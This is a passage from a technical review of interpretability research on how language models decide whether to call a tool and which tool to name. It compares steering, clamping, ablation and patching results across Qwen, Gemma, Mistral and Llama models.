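Within each type of question, they take the 10% with the highest scores and the 10% with the lowest. The vector v is the mean-difference vector between the two groups, top minus bottom, at the last token of the prompt. If they had instead ranked all the questions together, the top group might have been mostly arithmetic and the bottom group mostly trivia, and v would partly have been the difference between the two subjects.

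The top group can contain few or no questions on which the model calls a tool. Without steering, Qwen3-4B, the main model, calls a tool on 7% of the evaluation questions, all of them arithmetic. For the other question types, both groups probably contain almost only questions the model would answer directly. The vector therefore captures how strongly the model leans towards calling a tool, not only the difference between calling and answering.

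### Call rates at different strengths

They steer the model by adding αv to the hidden state at every position, at one layer. They first give Qwen3-4B one tool at a time. As α increases from −2 to +3, the call rate rises from near zero to between 0.79 and 1.0, depending on the tool, without falling at any step. The calls stay well formed until α = +3, when some calls to the tool with the highest unsteered call rate are malformed.

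The method also works in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, each with its own vector and layer. With all three tools available and no steering, the five models' call rates range from 7% for Qwen3-4B to 83% for Qwen3-30B. At α = −2, every model stops calling tools. At α = +2, four of them call a tool on every question and Qwen3-4B does so on 82%. The method has to bypass any visible reasoning before the decision.

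Chen and colleagues do not report steering with a random vector of the same length, but this is a small gap here. Such a vector might make the model's output worse, but it would be unlikely to stop tool calls when subtracted and produce usable ones when added.

The calls improve answers. With a live web search, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA rises from 0.29 with no searches to 0.56 with about 1.1 searches per question, and to 0.58 when the prompt also encourages searching. In the comparison across models, accuracy starts between 0.18 and 0.34 and peaks between 0.44 and 0.52. The evaluation questions come from the least popular tenth of PopQA, where searching almost always helps, so these gains don't show that the vector adds calls selectively.

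A separate experiment tests selectivity by sorting PopQA questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, from India's capital to a little-known Romanian river. Without steering, Qwen3-4B's score for calling a tool barely varies with popularity, but positive steering adds calls mostly on questions about obscure subjects. Because the unsteered scores vary so little, obscure questions are unlikely to have dominated the top group, so v is probably not just a direction for obscure subjects. It seems more likely that the rest of the hidden state contains information about how well the model knows the subject, and that this affects how the model responds to the same steering.

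### Where in the network steering works

Chen and colleagues also computed a vector at each layer of Qwen3-4B and added it at that layer, with strengths from −4 to +4. Below layer 7, even the largest strengths change the log-probability of a tool call by less than 2 nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability). The effect is strongest and steadiest at layers 21 to 24. At layer 22, the one they use, the log-probability varies by 37 nats, or about sixteen orders of magnitude in probability, and strengths between −2 and +2 account for 80% of that range.

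Steering has a less regular effect at later layers. At layer 27, α = −2 lowers the log-probability by 11.6 nats, but α = −4 lowers it by only 3.9. The softmax alone can't cause this reversal. If the scores for all tokens changed linearly with α, each token's log-probability would be a concave function of α, so once it started falling in one direction it would keep falling. The remaining layers or the final normalisation must therefore respond non-linearly to strong steering. The researchers suggest that the model forms the decision in the middle-to-late layers, and that steering after that acts increasingly on the output itself.

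Early layers may contain the information even though the effect there is weak. Verdini, Asonitis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering*, found that probes could decode the speed of speech at almost every depth of three speech models, but steering changed it only at middle depths. The tool-call study has no probe results by layer to compare with its map.

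### Tools outside the original three

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues kept the vector from the three-tool prompt and gave Qwen3-4B one of six other tools. They also computed a separate vector for each new tool and scaled all the vectors to the same length. The table shows how much each vector lowers the log-probability of a call, in nats, at α = −2.

| Tool | Vector from the original three tools | Tool's own vector |
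|---|---|---|
| Translation | 25.3 | 18.4 |
| Weather | 20.1 | 18.8 |
| Unit conversion | 26.8 | 23.1 |
| E-mail | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| SQL database | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| Stock prices | 23.9 | 16.6 |

The general vector has a larger effect than the tool's own vector for five of the six tools, which supports a general direction for calling. This doesn't show that the tools' own vectors are poor representations. Each comes from requests that match the tool and requests that don't, so the weather vector probably encodes the topic of weather as well as the decision to call. At a fixed length, the more of the vector encodes the topic, the less of it encodes that decision.

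The test only measures whether the vector suppresses tool calls on template requests that clearly need the tool, so it doesn't show that the vector can induce calls to new tools. The tools are also new only to the procedure that computed the vector, so a tool-calling tendency that the model learned in training could explain the transfer.

Steering also mostly leaves the choice of tool to the model. When α = +2 raises Qwen3-4B's call rate from 0.07 to 0.82, all calls on PopQA go to the search tool, 99% of those on arithmetic go to the calculator, and 90% of those on words and dates go to Python. Only arithmetic has unsteered calls for comparison, and all of them went to the calculator. Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b rarely choose Python at any steering strength and send most word and date questions to search or the calculator. At high strengths, they also call tools that do not exist. The same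 vector leads to different tools for different questions, so information about which tool to use must come from elsewhere in the model's activations.

### Clamping the projection

To test whether the projection on v determines if the model calls a tool, Chen and colleagues clamped it at every position. They express the clamped values in standard deviations (σ) from the average projection in unsteered runs. The table shows how often the model called a tool on 150 mixed questions.

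| Projection | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| −2σ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1σ | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| +1σ | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| +2σ | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| +3σ | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Ablation (zero) | 0.11 | 0.90 |

In Gemma-4-E4B, varying the projection within two standard deviations of its average moves the tool-call rate across nearly its whole range. In Qwen3-4B, the rate rises at every step but reaches only 0.16, compared with 0.82 from adding the vector at α = +2.

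Chen and colleagues suggest that clamping is weaker because it erases the differences between questions along v, which addition keeps. If the decision depends on the projection together with other features of the question, fixing the projection alone may have little effect on it.

The table supports the second part of this explanation. Without clamping, Qwen3-4B calls a tool on 5% of questions. If calls depended only on the projection, and projections were normally distributed, the threshold for a call would be about +1.6σ. Clamping to +2σ would then produce a call on every question, but it produces one on only 11%. Whether this model calls a tool must therefore depend in large part on something other than the projection at this layer.

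It is less clear that lost variation explains the gap between 0.16 and 0.82, because the two interventions may not have been equally strong. Adding αv raises the average projection by α‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the vector's length, and clamping to +tσ raises it by tσ. The doses match when

t = α‖v‖ / σ.

Chen and colleagues do not report ‖v‖ in units of σ, but we can estimate it roughly from how they built v. In a normal distribution, the averages of the top and bottom tenths are 3.5 standard deviations apart. Chen and colleagues ranked questions by score, not by projection, so the gap in projection is 3.5σ multiplied by the correlation between score and projection. If the correlation were 0.8, ‖v‖ would be 2.8σ, and adding 2v would move the average by 5.6σ, nearly twice as far as the largest clamp. The real figure may be a little lower, since σ here includes differences between types of question.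 On this estimate, the +3σ clamp should be compared with addition at about α = +1.

A larger clamp might close some, but not all, of the gap. After conversion to a normal scale, Qwen3-4B's call rates under clamping lie close to a straight line. Extending that line to +5.6σ, which is well beyond the data, gives a rate of about 0.4.

*Thinking Leakage* (Liu and Honavar, 2026) compares the two methods at the same average dose for a different behaviour. Liu and Honavar studied models that can answer with or without a written chain of thought. Further training had moved these models towards the thinking state even when thinking was switched off. They reversed this shift either by subtracting a multiple of a mean-difference vector or by clamping the projection to its original level. Averaged over 15 trained models, subtraction lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 0.304 to 0.226, and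 clamping lowered it to 0.240. The frequency of words typical of written reasoning fell from 7.22 to 4.77 per thousand tokens with subtraction and to 5.84 with clamping. Clamping had 82% of the effect of subtraction on accuracy and 56% on wording. Liu and Honavar also attribute clamping's weaker effect to the loss of variation, but the difference between the methods is much smaller than in Qwen3-4B, where the largest clamp adds 11 points to the call rate and steering adds 75.

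Clamping removes differences in the projection between positions as well as between questions. Chen and colleagues measured the average and σ at the last prompt token but clamped every position, so every word of the prompt and the answer gets a projection typical of that one token. Addition keeps the differences between positions. Clamping only the last prompt token would show how much clamping the other positions matters.

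Clamping can work better than addition. Verdini and colleagues measured both methods in the same unit, half the gap between the average projections for fast and slow speech. When they slowed Qwen3-TTS by two units, addition made 92% of its outputs run on without ending. Clamping reduced its speed from 3.54 to 2.14 words per second, and every output ended normally. The effect of addition accumulates as the model continues from its own altered output, while clamping stops pushing once the projection reaches the target. This accumulation should matter less for a tool call that depends mainly on the first token, but using one unit for both methods would still make the tool-call results much easier to interpret.

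### Why removing the component produces more calls

Ablation raises the call rate from 0.05 to 0.11 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.37 to 0.90 in Gemma-4-E4B. Calls increase even though v points towards calling, because the average projection onto v is negative in both models. Zero is 2.1σ above the average in Qwen3-4B and 1.3σ above it in Gemma-4-E4B, so setting the projection to zero pushes most states towards a call.

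Suppose the projection averages −1 before a tool call and −5 before a direct answer. The vector from answering to calling points in the positive direction, and adding it makes calls more likely. Ablation sets the projection to 0 in both cases, which is further in the calling direction than the average before a tool call.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, describe the general problem. A direction specifies which way a behaviour increases, but not the point at which it is absent. Treating zero as that point assumes that the origin of the activation space has a special meaning, and they argue that it usually doesn't, because typical hidden states are far from it. Their alternative is to choose a reference point from data:

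h′ = h − (h·u)u + (m·u)u + αr.

Here m is the average state without the behaviour, r is the mean-difference vector, and u is r scaled to length 1. Setting α = 0 gives every state the average projection of cases without the behaviour, and setting α = 1 gives every state the average projection of cases with it. For tool calls, α = 0 would correspond to an ordinary direct answer. As with clamping, the resulting projection doesn't depend on how far the prompt had already moved it.

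Chen and colleagues note that the ablation results agree with the clamping results. Ablation is a clamp to zero, so the two must match apart from sampling noise. Their agreement confirms that the researchers located zero correctly, but it adds no independent evidence about the direction.

Without intervention, Gemma-4-E4B searches on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 69% of those about popular ones. After ablation, it searches on 99% and 97%. They also infer from this that the signal separating known from unknown facts lies along v. This may be right, but any intervention that pushes both rates close to 100% would shrink the gap between them. A better test would clamp the projection to a value that keeps the overall call rate near normal and check whether the gap remains.

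Ablation in July should have moved most tool states away from a call, so the position of zero doesn't fully explain why calls rose. The August experiment at least has a matched baseline, because its no-intervention row uses the same prompts.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Where they read the state | At "###" markers throughout a worked solution | At the last prompt token, before any answer |
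| Contrast | Reasoning minus one tool | High minus low probability of calling any tool |
| Source of the labels | GPT-4o's choices | The model's own probabilities |
| Data | 60 transcripts | A few thousand questions |
| Format | Headings defined in the prompt | Native tool-calling format |
| Models | Mistral and Llama 3.1 | Qwen3, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss |
| Steering | At heading markers, strength 1 | At every position, several strengths |

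Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. In both studies, a mean-difference vector changes tool use. In July, the cosines between the vector and individual states led Chen and colleagues to doubt that there was a stable direction. In August, they reported no such cosines and relied on steering and transfer.

The August data also show that the July test was too strict in requiring states before a tool call to have a consistent sign along the vector. In Gemma-4-E4B, zero is 1.3σ above the average projection, so if the projections are normally distributed, only about 10% of questions have a positive projection. The model calls a tool on 37% of all questions, so many of its calls must come from states with a negative component along the vector that promotes calling. These calls would look irregular under the July test, even though clamping the projection in this model moves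 the call rate from 0.01 to 1.00.

The choice of contrast probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. A vector for one tool includes whatever is specific to that tool, while the August vector averages over questions suited to three tools. The July vectors could still share a common part. If three vectors of equal length have pairwise cosines of 0.45, near the middle of the July range, their average has a cosine of about 0.8 with each. Steering all three July tools with that average would show whether it works as a general vector, though the average would also contain the reasoning state that all three share.

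The July states could have been so spread out because of where they were read. A heading marker may come after several calls and an error message, whereas the end of the prompt comes before any call.

The prompt format matters most for the hypothesis because Qwen3's weights are more likely to hold a direction for its trained tool-call token than for headings that a prompt defines. *Present but Rescaled* (Pinto, 2026) compared steering on the same items presented as plain chat and as an episode in which the model reasons and uses tools. The vectors still had an effect in the second format, but the size of the effect changed. Changing the format could therefore alter how well a vector works without removing the direction.

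No model appears in both studies, so their results can't separate the effects of format and training. Running the August procedure on Llama-3.1-8B with both formats would separate them. Chen and colleagues could also compare the general vector with the six vectors they computed for individual tools. High cosine similarities would show that the tools share a direction, which successful steering alone can't establish.

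## How the prompt produces the decision to call a tool

The vector that Chen and colleagues reported in August controls whether a model calls a tool, but it does not explain how a long prompt brings the model into a state in which it calls a tool or answers directly. In October 2026, Gong and colleagues traced this process in Qwen3-8B. They found a tool-call vector by changing a single word of the request, and they argue that this vector mostly reflects suppression, meaning that the format instructions in the prompt incline the model to call a tool and certain requests counteract this. They provide good evidence that many kinds of prompt act on one internal variable. Their account of suppression is plausible, but it depends on which requests count as neutral.

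### Changing one verb

Each prompt contains a short programming task and offers one tool, which writes text to a file. The request begins with a verb. Qwen3-8B tends to open a tool call when this is an execution verb (add, build, complete, save or write) and to answer in text when it is an analysis verb (discuss, explore, inspect, review or study). The two prompts in a pair differ only in this verb, so any difference between the two runs must come from it. For example, one prompt asks the model to "save" the function body in a file and the other to "explore" it.

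Gong and colleagues collected 500 such pairs for each of seven models, computed the vector from 300 of them and tested it on the other 200. They kept a pair only if the execution prompt led to a call and the analysis prompt led to text, so the starting call rates of 100% and 0% result from this selection.

The selection also makes it easier for an intervention to reach 100%. In every pair used to compute the vector, one prompt leads to a tool call and the other to a direct answer, so the average difference is probably large enough to change the decision. The verb is also known to change the decision in every test pair. A 100% result therefore shows that the intervention reproduces the verb's effect wherever the verb has one, but shows little about requests where the verb does not change the decision. Gong and colleagues do not report how many pairs they discarded.

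### Locating the decision at layer 24

Patching hidden states from each execution prompt into the run on the matching analysis prompt shows where the decision forms. The patches were made at different layers and at two positions, the verb and the last token of the prompt. In the early layers, copying the state at the verb switches the decision. In later layers, copying the state at the last token switches it instead, because attention heads have by then carried the relevant information there. At layer 24 of 36, copying the last token's state produces a call on all the held-out analysis prompts.

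The first output token depends only on the final state at the last position. Copying that state at the top layer would therefore reproduce the execution run exactly, so some layer had to reach 100%. Reaching 100% with twelve layers left after the copy is informative because their attention heads can still attend to the rest of the prompt, which contains the analysis verb.

A linear probe at the last position distinguishes the two kinds of request much earlier, with an AUROC above 0.9 from layer 1. Since the verb and the decision coincide in every pair, this early probe may be detecting only the verb.

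### The vector and its effect on the logit

The tool-call vector is the mean difference at layer 24 and the last prompt position,

μ = mean over pairs of (execution state − analysis state).

When Gong and colleagues add μ to the analysis state at that single position, every held-out analysis prompt produces a call. When they instead subtract μ from the execution state there, no execution prompt produces one.

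They measure the size of the effect with two ratios. Write z for the average logit of the tool-call token:

sufficiency = (z for analysis with μ added − z for analysis) / (z for execution − z for analysis)

necessity = (z for execution − z for execution with μ subtracted) / (z for execution − z for analysis)

Without intervention, z is 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ on analysis prompts raises z to 32.50, so sufficiency is 7.39 / 7.17 ≈ 1.03. Subtracting μ on execution prompts lowers z to 24.80, so necessity is 7.48 / 7.17 ≈ 1.04. Both ratios would be about 1 if the remaining layers responded linearly to the state at this position and nothing else differed between the runs. The response is therefore close to linear on these prompts.

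The name "necessity" overstates what the second ratio measures. Subtracting μ is enough to stop a call, but the model might still be able to produce calls in some other way.

In a separate test on 300 pairs, Gong and colleagues compared neighbouring layers, using random vectors of equal length as controls. At layer 22, adding the vector made the model call a tool on 82.0% of analysis prompts, and after subtracting it the model still called one on 45.7% of execution prompts. Of the four layers tested, layer 24 was the earliest at which both interventions worked completely. The random vector at layer 24 also produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, but those at the other three layers produced almost none. Testing many random vectors at layer 24 would show whether this one pointed partly towards calling or whether the layer is unusually easy to disturb.

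### Transfer to other tools and conversations

The vector comes from requests about code, so it could be specific to writing files. To test this, Gong and colleagues used 100 new pairs each for web search, SQL queries and e-mail, with new tool descriptions and verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". Adding the vector produced a call on every prompt that had led to text, and subtracting it stopped every call. A random vector of equal length changed no decisions. They rescaled the vector for each domain using labelled pairs from that domain, so the result supports a shared direction but does not show that one fixed vector works in every domain.

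Gong and colleagues tested on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, without rescaling. The prompts are 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, offer 16 to 43 tools, and include earlier calls and their results. At the next turn, subtracting the coding vector suppressed 36.7% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and adding it switched 70.0% of text turns to calls. With the random vector, these figures were 1.5% and 0.0%. They give no confidence intervals. With about 200 turns in each test, the margins would be roughly seven percentage points for suppression and six for switching, or wider if several turns come from the same conversation.

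The vector's effect depends on the context. On text turns in τ²-Bench, adding it raises the tool-call logit by 19.42, more than twice the rise on coding prompts, but switches fewer decisions. The tool-call logit may start much further below the logits of competing tokens on these turns, or the vector may raise those logits too.

The last transfer test uses requests without an action verb, such as a question that begins "Is it true that" or a remark that the user hasn't got round to something. Qwen3-8B called a tool on 160 of the requests that Gong and colleagues selected. Subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of these calls. Subtracting 1.5 times the vector stopped all of them, while subtracting a random vector of the same length stopped 16.2%. Gong and colleagues did not try to induce calls on such requests.

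They repeated the tests on six other models, computing a separate vector for each. In the table, all figures except the number of layers are percentages of decisions switched.

| Model | Layers left after the intervention | New tools (rescaled) | τ²-Bench calls stopped | τ²-Bench text turns switched | Calls stopped without an action verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 87.7 | 61.3 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
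| Qwen3-8B | 12 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 70.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 69.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 15 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 5 | 43.0 | 95.5 | 45.0 | 35.5 |

IBM's Granite model gives the weakest results. Subtracting 1.5 times its vector stops 88.5% of calls on requests without an action verb, so the original vector may be too short for those requests. But length can't fully explain the weak results, because even after rescaling, the vector switches only 43.0% of decisions on new tools.

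The scores for the two Qwen3.5 models are weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than they appear, because the intervention comes just before the last layer, where changing the state is close to changing the output directly. Although Qwen3.5-4B's vector comes from telecom conversations in τ²-Bench, the same domain as its τ²-Bench test, it switches only 7.5% of text turns.

Stopping a call is weaker evidence than starting one, because any large disturbance can stop a call. On requests without an action verb, random vectors at 1.5 times the length stopped between 5.4% and 73.8% of calls, depending on the model. In τ²-Bench, random vectors never changed a text turn into a call in any of the seven models.

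### What each part of the scaffold does

To find out how the prompt sets this variable, Gong and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B's first token begins a tool call. They compared analysis verbs with five verbs they regard as neutral: consider, handle, take, use and process.

| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
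| No tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Filler text in place of the tool description | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The tendency to call comes from the format template. When the template is the entire scaffold, the model opens a call on nearly every request, even though the prompt describes no tool. It almost never opens one when the template is missing, even if the tool description is still there. This may be partly because the template contains the tool-call token and shows where it goes. The template also probably appeared in most of Qwen3's training on tools, in which case it would trigger a behaviour the model had already learned.

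The tool description makes the model more selective. Without it, the call probability is 0.54 higher for neutral requests than for analysis requests. Filler text of the same length lowers the probability for both kinds of request and leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 0.58. The real description widens the gap to 0.85, so its content matters as well as its length.

Another experiment shows that the effect of a verb depends on the tool. With the file-writing tool, "write" leads to a call on 100% of requests and "review" on 4%. When the tool submits a review instead, "review" leads to a call on 100% and "write" on 34%. So "review" discourages a call only when the available tool doesn't suit it. Gong and colleagues report only call rates for this experiment. Measuring where the "review" prompts with the review tool fall along μ would be useful, because μ comes from pairs in which "review" always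 led to text. A high projection would show that the direction follows the decision rather than the verb.

### Whether analysis requests suppress calls

The mean difference would be the same whether execution verbs pushed the state towards calling a tool or analysis verbs pushed it away. Gong and colleagues favour the second explanation and support it by examining which components write along μ.

The gap between execution and analysis prompts along μ is close to zero for the first fifteen layers and grows sharply in layers 20 to 23. In those four layers, 77.7% of the growth comes from the MLPs, the small networks in each layer that process every position separately. The rest comes from attention heads. To see what the MLPs contribute, Gong and colleagues used transcoders, which are substitute networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of features. Each feature has an activation,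 which depends on the input, and a fixed direction in which it changes the hidden state. They score each feature by

κ = (average activation on execution prompts − average activation on analysis prompts) × (the feature's direction projected on μ, with μ scaled to length 1).

Suppose a hypothetical feature has an activation of 1 on execution prompts and 5 on analysis prompts, and its direction has a projection of −0.5. Its score would be (1 − 5) × (−0.5) = +2. The feature pushes the state away from a call on both kinds of prompt, but it pushes harder on analysis prompts, so it widens the gap by 2.

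Summed over the four layers, features that are more active on analysis prompts have about twice the total absolute score of those more active on execution prompts. The ratio exceeds 1 in all seven models, ranging from 1.30 to 3.26. One of the strongest features in Qwen3-8B responds to "discuss" and "explore", and its direction aligns with output words such as "none" and "nothing". When Gong and colleagues switched off the five strongest suppressing features, out of 655,360, the call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off random features from the same layers left it at 2.5%. (The starting rate is 3.0% because six of the 200 analysis prompts in this test already led to a call.)

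These features suppress calls but may account for only part of the vector. In layer 23, the absolute scores of all features add up to 7.4, while the MLP itself contributes 22.5 to the gap. The definitions imply that both figures use the same units, so the transcoder appears to capture no more than a third of that layer's effect.

Another difficulty is that the size of each verb's effect depends on the baseline. In a test on 300 tasks, neutral verbs led to calls 86.7% of the time, execution verbs 100% and analysis verbs 0%. Compared with neutral verbs, analysis verbs have a far larger effect than execution verbs. But when the request stated the task without a verb, the call rate was 32.3%. Compared with that baseline, execution verbs add about 68 percentage points and analysis verbs remove only about 32. Neutral verbs such as "handle", "use" and "process" are arguably instructions to act,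 so they may already push the model towards a call. The projections of neutral and verbless requests on μ would help settle this, but Gong and colleagues report only the call rates for these requests.

### How much depends on the projection

Gong and colleagues used a more elaborate experiment to test whether the decision depends on the projection along μ. For each pair, they swapped the MLP outputs of layers 20 to 23 at the last position between the execution and analysis runs. At layer 24, they then restored either the original projection along μ or everything except that projection. The table gives the resulting call rates.

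| State at layer 24 | Execution prompts | Analysis prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| After the swap | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| After the swap, with the original projection restored | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Original state, with only the projection from the swap | 58.0% | 99.5% |

The last row is the cleanest test because only one coordinate differs from the original state. The swap moves that coordinate about three quarters of the way to the other side. On analysis prompts, this raises the call rate from 3.0% to 99.5%. This is much stronger control than Chen and colleagues achieved by clamping the projection in Qwen3-4B, though in this test each prompt receives a value from its own pair and only one position changes.

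Other parts of the state also affect whether the model calls the tool. On execution prompts, changing the projection alone reduces calls to 58.0%, but swapping the complete MLP outputs reduces them only to 93.0%. The rest of the swapped output must therefore make calls more likely, partly offsetting the change in projection.

Judging by the same numbers, the threshold for a call is probably nearer to the analysis states than to the execution states. The execution states can be moved three quarters of the way towards the analysis states, and the model still calls a tool more than half the time. Switching off the five suppressing features moves the analysis states only 9% of the way towards the execution states, but raises the call rate by more than twenty points. We would expect this if the model calls a tool unless something in the request counts clearly against it.

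### Evidence from two other groups

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found a similar bias in six models, four of which are not in Gong's study. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states into features, to find features that accompany calls and features that accompany requests for missing details. Let m be the average activation of the call features minus that of the no-call features. They fitted

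P(call) = σ(βm + β₀),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Without a bias, β₀ would be zero and equal activations would give a probability of 0.5. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fit gives β = 4.0 and a probability of 0.89 at m = 0. The model is undecided only when the no-call features are stronger by 0.53. The balance point lies on the same side in all six models.

The point of equal activation depends on which features the researchers choose and how they scale them, so it isn't a natural neutral point. To address this, Shi and colleagues retrained the autoencoders with different settings, and the bias kept its sign in 34 of 36 cases. They describe the bias as independent of activations, but a format template in every prompt could produce the same constant offset, so their account is compatible with Gong's. They also detected the offset in Qwen3.5-4B before post-training,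 so at least some of the tendency to call a tool is already in the weights at that stage. Steering against the offset raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 37.6% to 54.6% on cases that need no call and lowered it by 4.7 points on cases that do. It did not improve overall accuracy in either Gemma model. All their experiments cover single turns.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence for competing influences in Qwen3-8B itself. Liu, Lin and colleagues offered models a tool that could not help but whose arguments fitted the request, such as a Nintendo price checker for a question about a PlayStation game. Qwen3-8B opened a call in 34% of these cases, compared with 0.04% when the tool was chosen at random. They then identified one set of attention links that checks whether the tool is relevant and another that matches details in the request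 to the tool's arguments. The matching links include strong attention from the end of the prompt to the format instructions.

On a test set where the model normally called a tool 53% of the time, blocking the relevance links raised the rate to 100%, and blocking the matching links lowered it to 10%. The rise is consistent with a model that calls tools by default and is normally restrained by the relevance check. But the fall shows that the match between request and tool also promotes calls, so Liu and colleagues' results don't support an explanation based on suppression alone.

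### One variable with many inputs

The verb, the task, the tool description, the format template and the earlier conversation all affect whether Qwen3-8B calls a tool. The vector that Gong and colleagues obtained by varying only the verb still works when the others change. The simplest explanation is that the model learned one internal variable for opening a tool call and computes its value from whatever the prompt contains. If so, new prompts would differ in how the model computes that value, and would not each need a new direction.

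This variable is more than the logit of the tool-call token. When Gong and colleagues read that logit directly from intermediate states, the difference between execution and analysis prompts first exceeded 1 at layer 27, after the vector already controls the decision. The vector also changes how later layers use the prompt. Three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 attend more to the format template on execution prompts. Adding μ on an analysis prompt raises one head's contribution to the tool-call logit from 1.43 to 6.91, close to its 6.99 on execution prompts.

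The process that sets and uses the variable is much less compact than the variable itself. A set of 18 components could reproduce the tool-call signal almost perfectly, but random sets of the same size also recovered 98% of it. When only the most important connections between components were kept, it took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components to recover 81% of the signal. The variable at layer 24 can therefore be linear even if the process around it is complicated and distributed.

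The geometry remains largely untested. Gong and colleagues don't report how closely the differences for individual pairs align with μ, the property that looked irregular in the July study of headings. Gong's and Chen's groups both computed vectors for Qwen3-4B, one from verbs and the other from call probabilities. Comparing these vectors at the same layer would show whether the two methods find the same direction.

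Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their account of how the vector forms is based on selected coding prompts with one fixed scaffold, and that it doesn't explain in detail how the model combines the scaffold with the request. They add that requests with and without an action verb could produce the same state in different ways. Their experiments test only whether the model opens a call, not whether it then picks a suitable tool, supplies valid arguments or completes the task.

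## Which tool the model picks

After a model opens a call, it still has to name a tool. In August, Chen and colleagues found that steering the decision to call mostly doesn't change which tool the model names, so a direction for the choice of tool would have to be separate. This choice is also a harder case for the linear representation hypothesis, because the prompt supplies the options. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, found that an average over two example requests per tool is enough to redirect most calls. They posted the study in May and later revised it to count successes more strictly. They have good evidence that the effect begins before the output layer, but it is less clear whether the averages represent the tools themselves or the kinds of request that go with them.

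### A vector for each tool

The main prompt lists the names and arguments of 15 tools, such as `get_weather` and `translate`, without descriptions. It then gives a request that clearly needs one of them. Wu and colleagues write the beginning of the model's answer, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the model has to call a tool and the next token it writes is the first token of a name.

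For each tool, they average the hidden states at this last prompt token over two example requests. They call the result t_a, for tool a, its tool vector. To read which tool a new request needs, they look for the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to the request's hidden state. To move a call from tool a to tool b, they add the difference between the two vectors:

h′ = h + α(t_b − t_a).

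They do this once, at the last prompt token, and the model writes the rest of its answer normally. In the main experiment, α is 0.7 and they intervene at the last layer.

With α = 1, the intervention would turn t_a, one tool's average state, into t_b, the other's. At the last layer, this state alone determines the first output token, so steering succeeds as long as the average of two states that lead to "translate" also leads to "translate". This is a weak condition, so the results from earlier layers are more informative about the hypothesis.

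In the models with at least 4 billion parameters, calls begin to switch at strengths between about 0.50 and 0.61, just past the midpoint between the two averages. Wu and colleagues note that the call flips at a single strength while the similarities to the two tool vectors change smoothly, and they take this to mean that steering switches the call rather than blurring it. But a model that always writes its highest-scoring token has to flip at some point, whatever happens inside it.

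### How often the call switches

Wu and colleagues tested all 210 ordered pairs of the fifteen tools on a third request that was not used to compute the vectors. They counted a success only if the model wrote the target tool's full name. They also tested 30 pairs from each of three sets of real APIs, the interfaces through which programs use outside services. Two sets come from the airline and retail parts of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and the third comes from ToolBench, a large collection of web services. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the model switched to the target tool.

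| Model | 15 synthetic tools | Airline | Retail | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 | 57 | 10 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73 | 70 | 47 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78 | 47 | 43 | 33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71 | 77 | 50 | 30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 70 | 77 | 30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78 | 60 | 37 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73 | 57 | 47 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 60 | 57 | 27 |

Without steering, these models name the target in 0 to 1% of the synthetic pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs in the three models where Wu and colleagues tried them. The steering vectors clearly have a specific effect, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the 210 pairs share 15 requests and 15 targets. Testing on a different request moves the rate by up to 19 percentage points, and resampling both requests and targets gives margins of about 20 points either way.

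The first version's abstract, which is still on the ICML conference listing of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, gives higher figures of 93–100% for models of this size. The scoring rule accounts for at least part of the drop. If a correct first token counts as a success, the revised results for the same eight models are 81–100%.

Wu and colleagues ran the real-API tests with requests they had also used to build the vectors, so they wrote new requests for three of the models. With the new requests, the success rate was 47–63% on the airline tools, 27–53% on retail and 20–33% on ToolBench, so reuse had not inflated the results by much.

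They also tried a vector for a single tool, which is closer to what the hypothesis describes than a vector for a pair. It runs from the average of all fifteen tool vectors to the target tool's vector, so using it doesn't require knowing which tool the model would otherwise call. At the last layer, it switches 68–80% as many calls as the pair vector. It may switch fewer only because its effective strength is lower. If the fifteen vectors were equally far apart, a step along the single-tool direction would close 73% as much of the gap between two tools as an equally long step along the pair direction. A strength of 0.7 would then be equivalent to 0.51 along the pair direction, which is about where calls begin to switch.

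### Names that begin with the same word

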